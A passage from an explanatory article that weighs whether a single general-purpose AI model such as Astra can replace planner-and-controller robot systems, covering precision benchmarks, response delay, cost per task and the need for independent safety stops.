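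After 33 attempts, the program played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with both hands and scored 0.90 on a combined measure of wrong and missing notes, where 1 is perfect. A policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.89. When the researchers moved the tune up two semitones without letting Astra revise the code, the program's score fell to 0.68. On an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne, Astra's program reached 0.60 after 150 attempts. The slow model and the fast program again form two layers, but the program can adapt only in ways that Astra wrote into it.

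### The argument that the division is ending

A single general model would remove much of what makes hierarchical robots unreliable. Nobody would have to choose an interface or record demonstrations, and there would be no planner's command for a controller to ignore. The argument that such a model will replace both layers depends on five premises.

**It understands tasks better than trained controllers do.** The evidence is strong. Astra solved open-instruction tasks in RoboDojo about seven times as often as the best trained policy in that group, and it followed requests that trained controllers tend to ignore. But this alone does not favour a single-layer system, because a hierarchical system can get the same understanding by using the same model as its planner, as Harness VLA does.

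Most of the evidence suggests that Astra does not move precisely enough. It succeeded in 4% of RoboDojo's precision tasks and 11% of the GeoMotion scenes, and trained policies did far better at inserting tubes and building towers. Supporters can point to the improvement on RoboDojo from GPT-5.5's 0.9% to Astra's 22.5% under identical conditions. They can also argue that the tests withheld useful information, since depth maps, force readings and demonstrations each raised success in at least some tests, and none of them requires retraining the model. Astra's 72.5% on the touch benchmark suggests that its lack of precision is partly due to the information it receives.

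Slow responses are a problem when general-purpose models control the arm directly. Jedlicki and colleagues measured an average of 18.3 seconds per model call. A controller that makes ten decisions a second is about 180 times as fast. In most of the simulated tests, the simulation paused during each call, which hides the delay.

A robot that moves for two seconds and waits 18 for the next call is in motion a tenth of the time. Longer movements between calls help only while nothing unexpected happens. Having the model write a program avoids the delay, as in the piano example, but puts a separate fast layer back into the system. For slow work with objects that stay put, such as tidying a table overnight, the delay may not matter.

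Direct control by a general-purpose model is cheap enough to use. RoboMME cost $0.39 per episode at the token prices that Jedlicki and colleagues assumed. Each episode needed an average of 9.5 model calls, which took almost three minutes, so one robot could complete at most about 20 tasks an hour, for about $8 in model fees.

A trained controller such as π0 runs on a consumer graphics card, but demonstrations have to be recorded first. If recording and training for one task cost $500, an invented figure, the general model would be cheaper for the first 1,300 repetitions, or about 60 hours of work. This favours general models for varied jobs done a few times each and trained controllers for a production line. The comparison would change if prices fell or if one trained controller covered many tasks.

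Zhang and colleagues had to stop their real-robot tests, which is the clearest evidence against the premise that direct control is safe enough. In both their system and GPT-GEAR, the geometry software rejects targets that the arm can't reach but doesn't guarantee a collision-free path, so the arm could hit a shelf on its way to a valid target.

A general model can refuse a dangerous request, as Gemini 4 Argon did in Google's tests, but this does not prevent clumsy movements when it carries out a safe request. Zhang and colleagues call for safety checks and stopping mechanisms that don't rely on the model's own judgment, so even a robot run by one general model would keep a separate safety layer below it.
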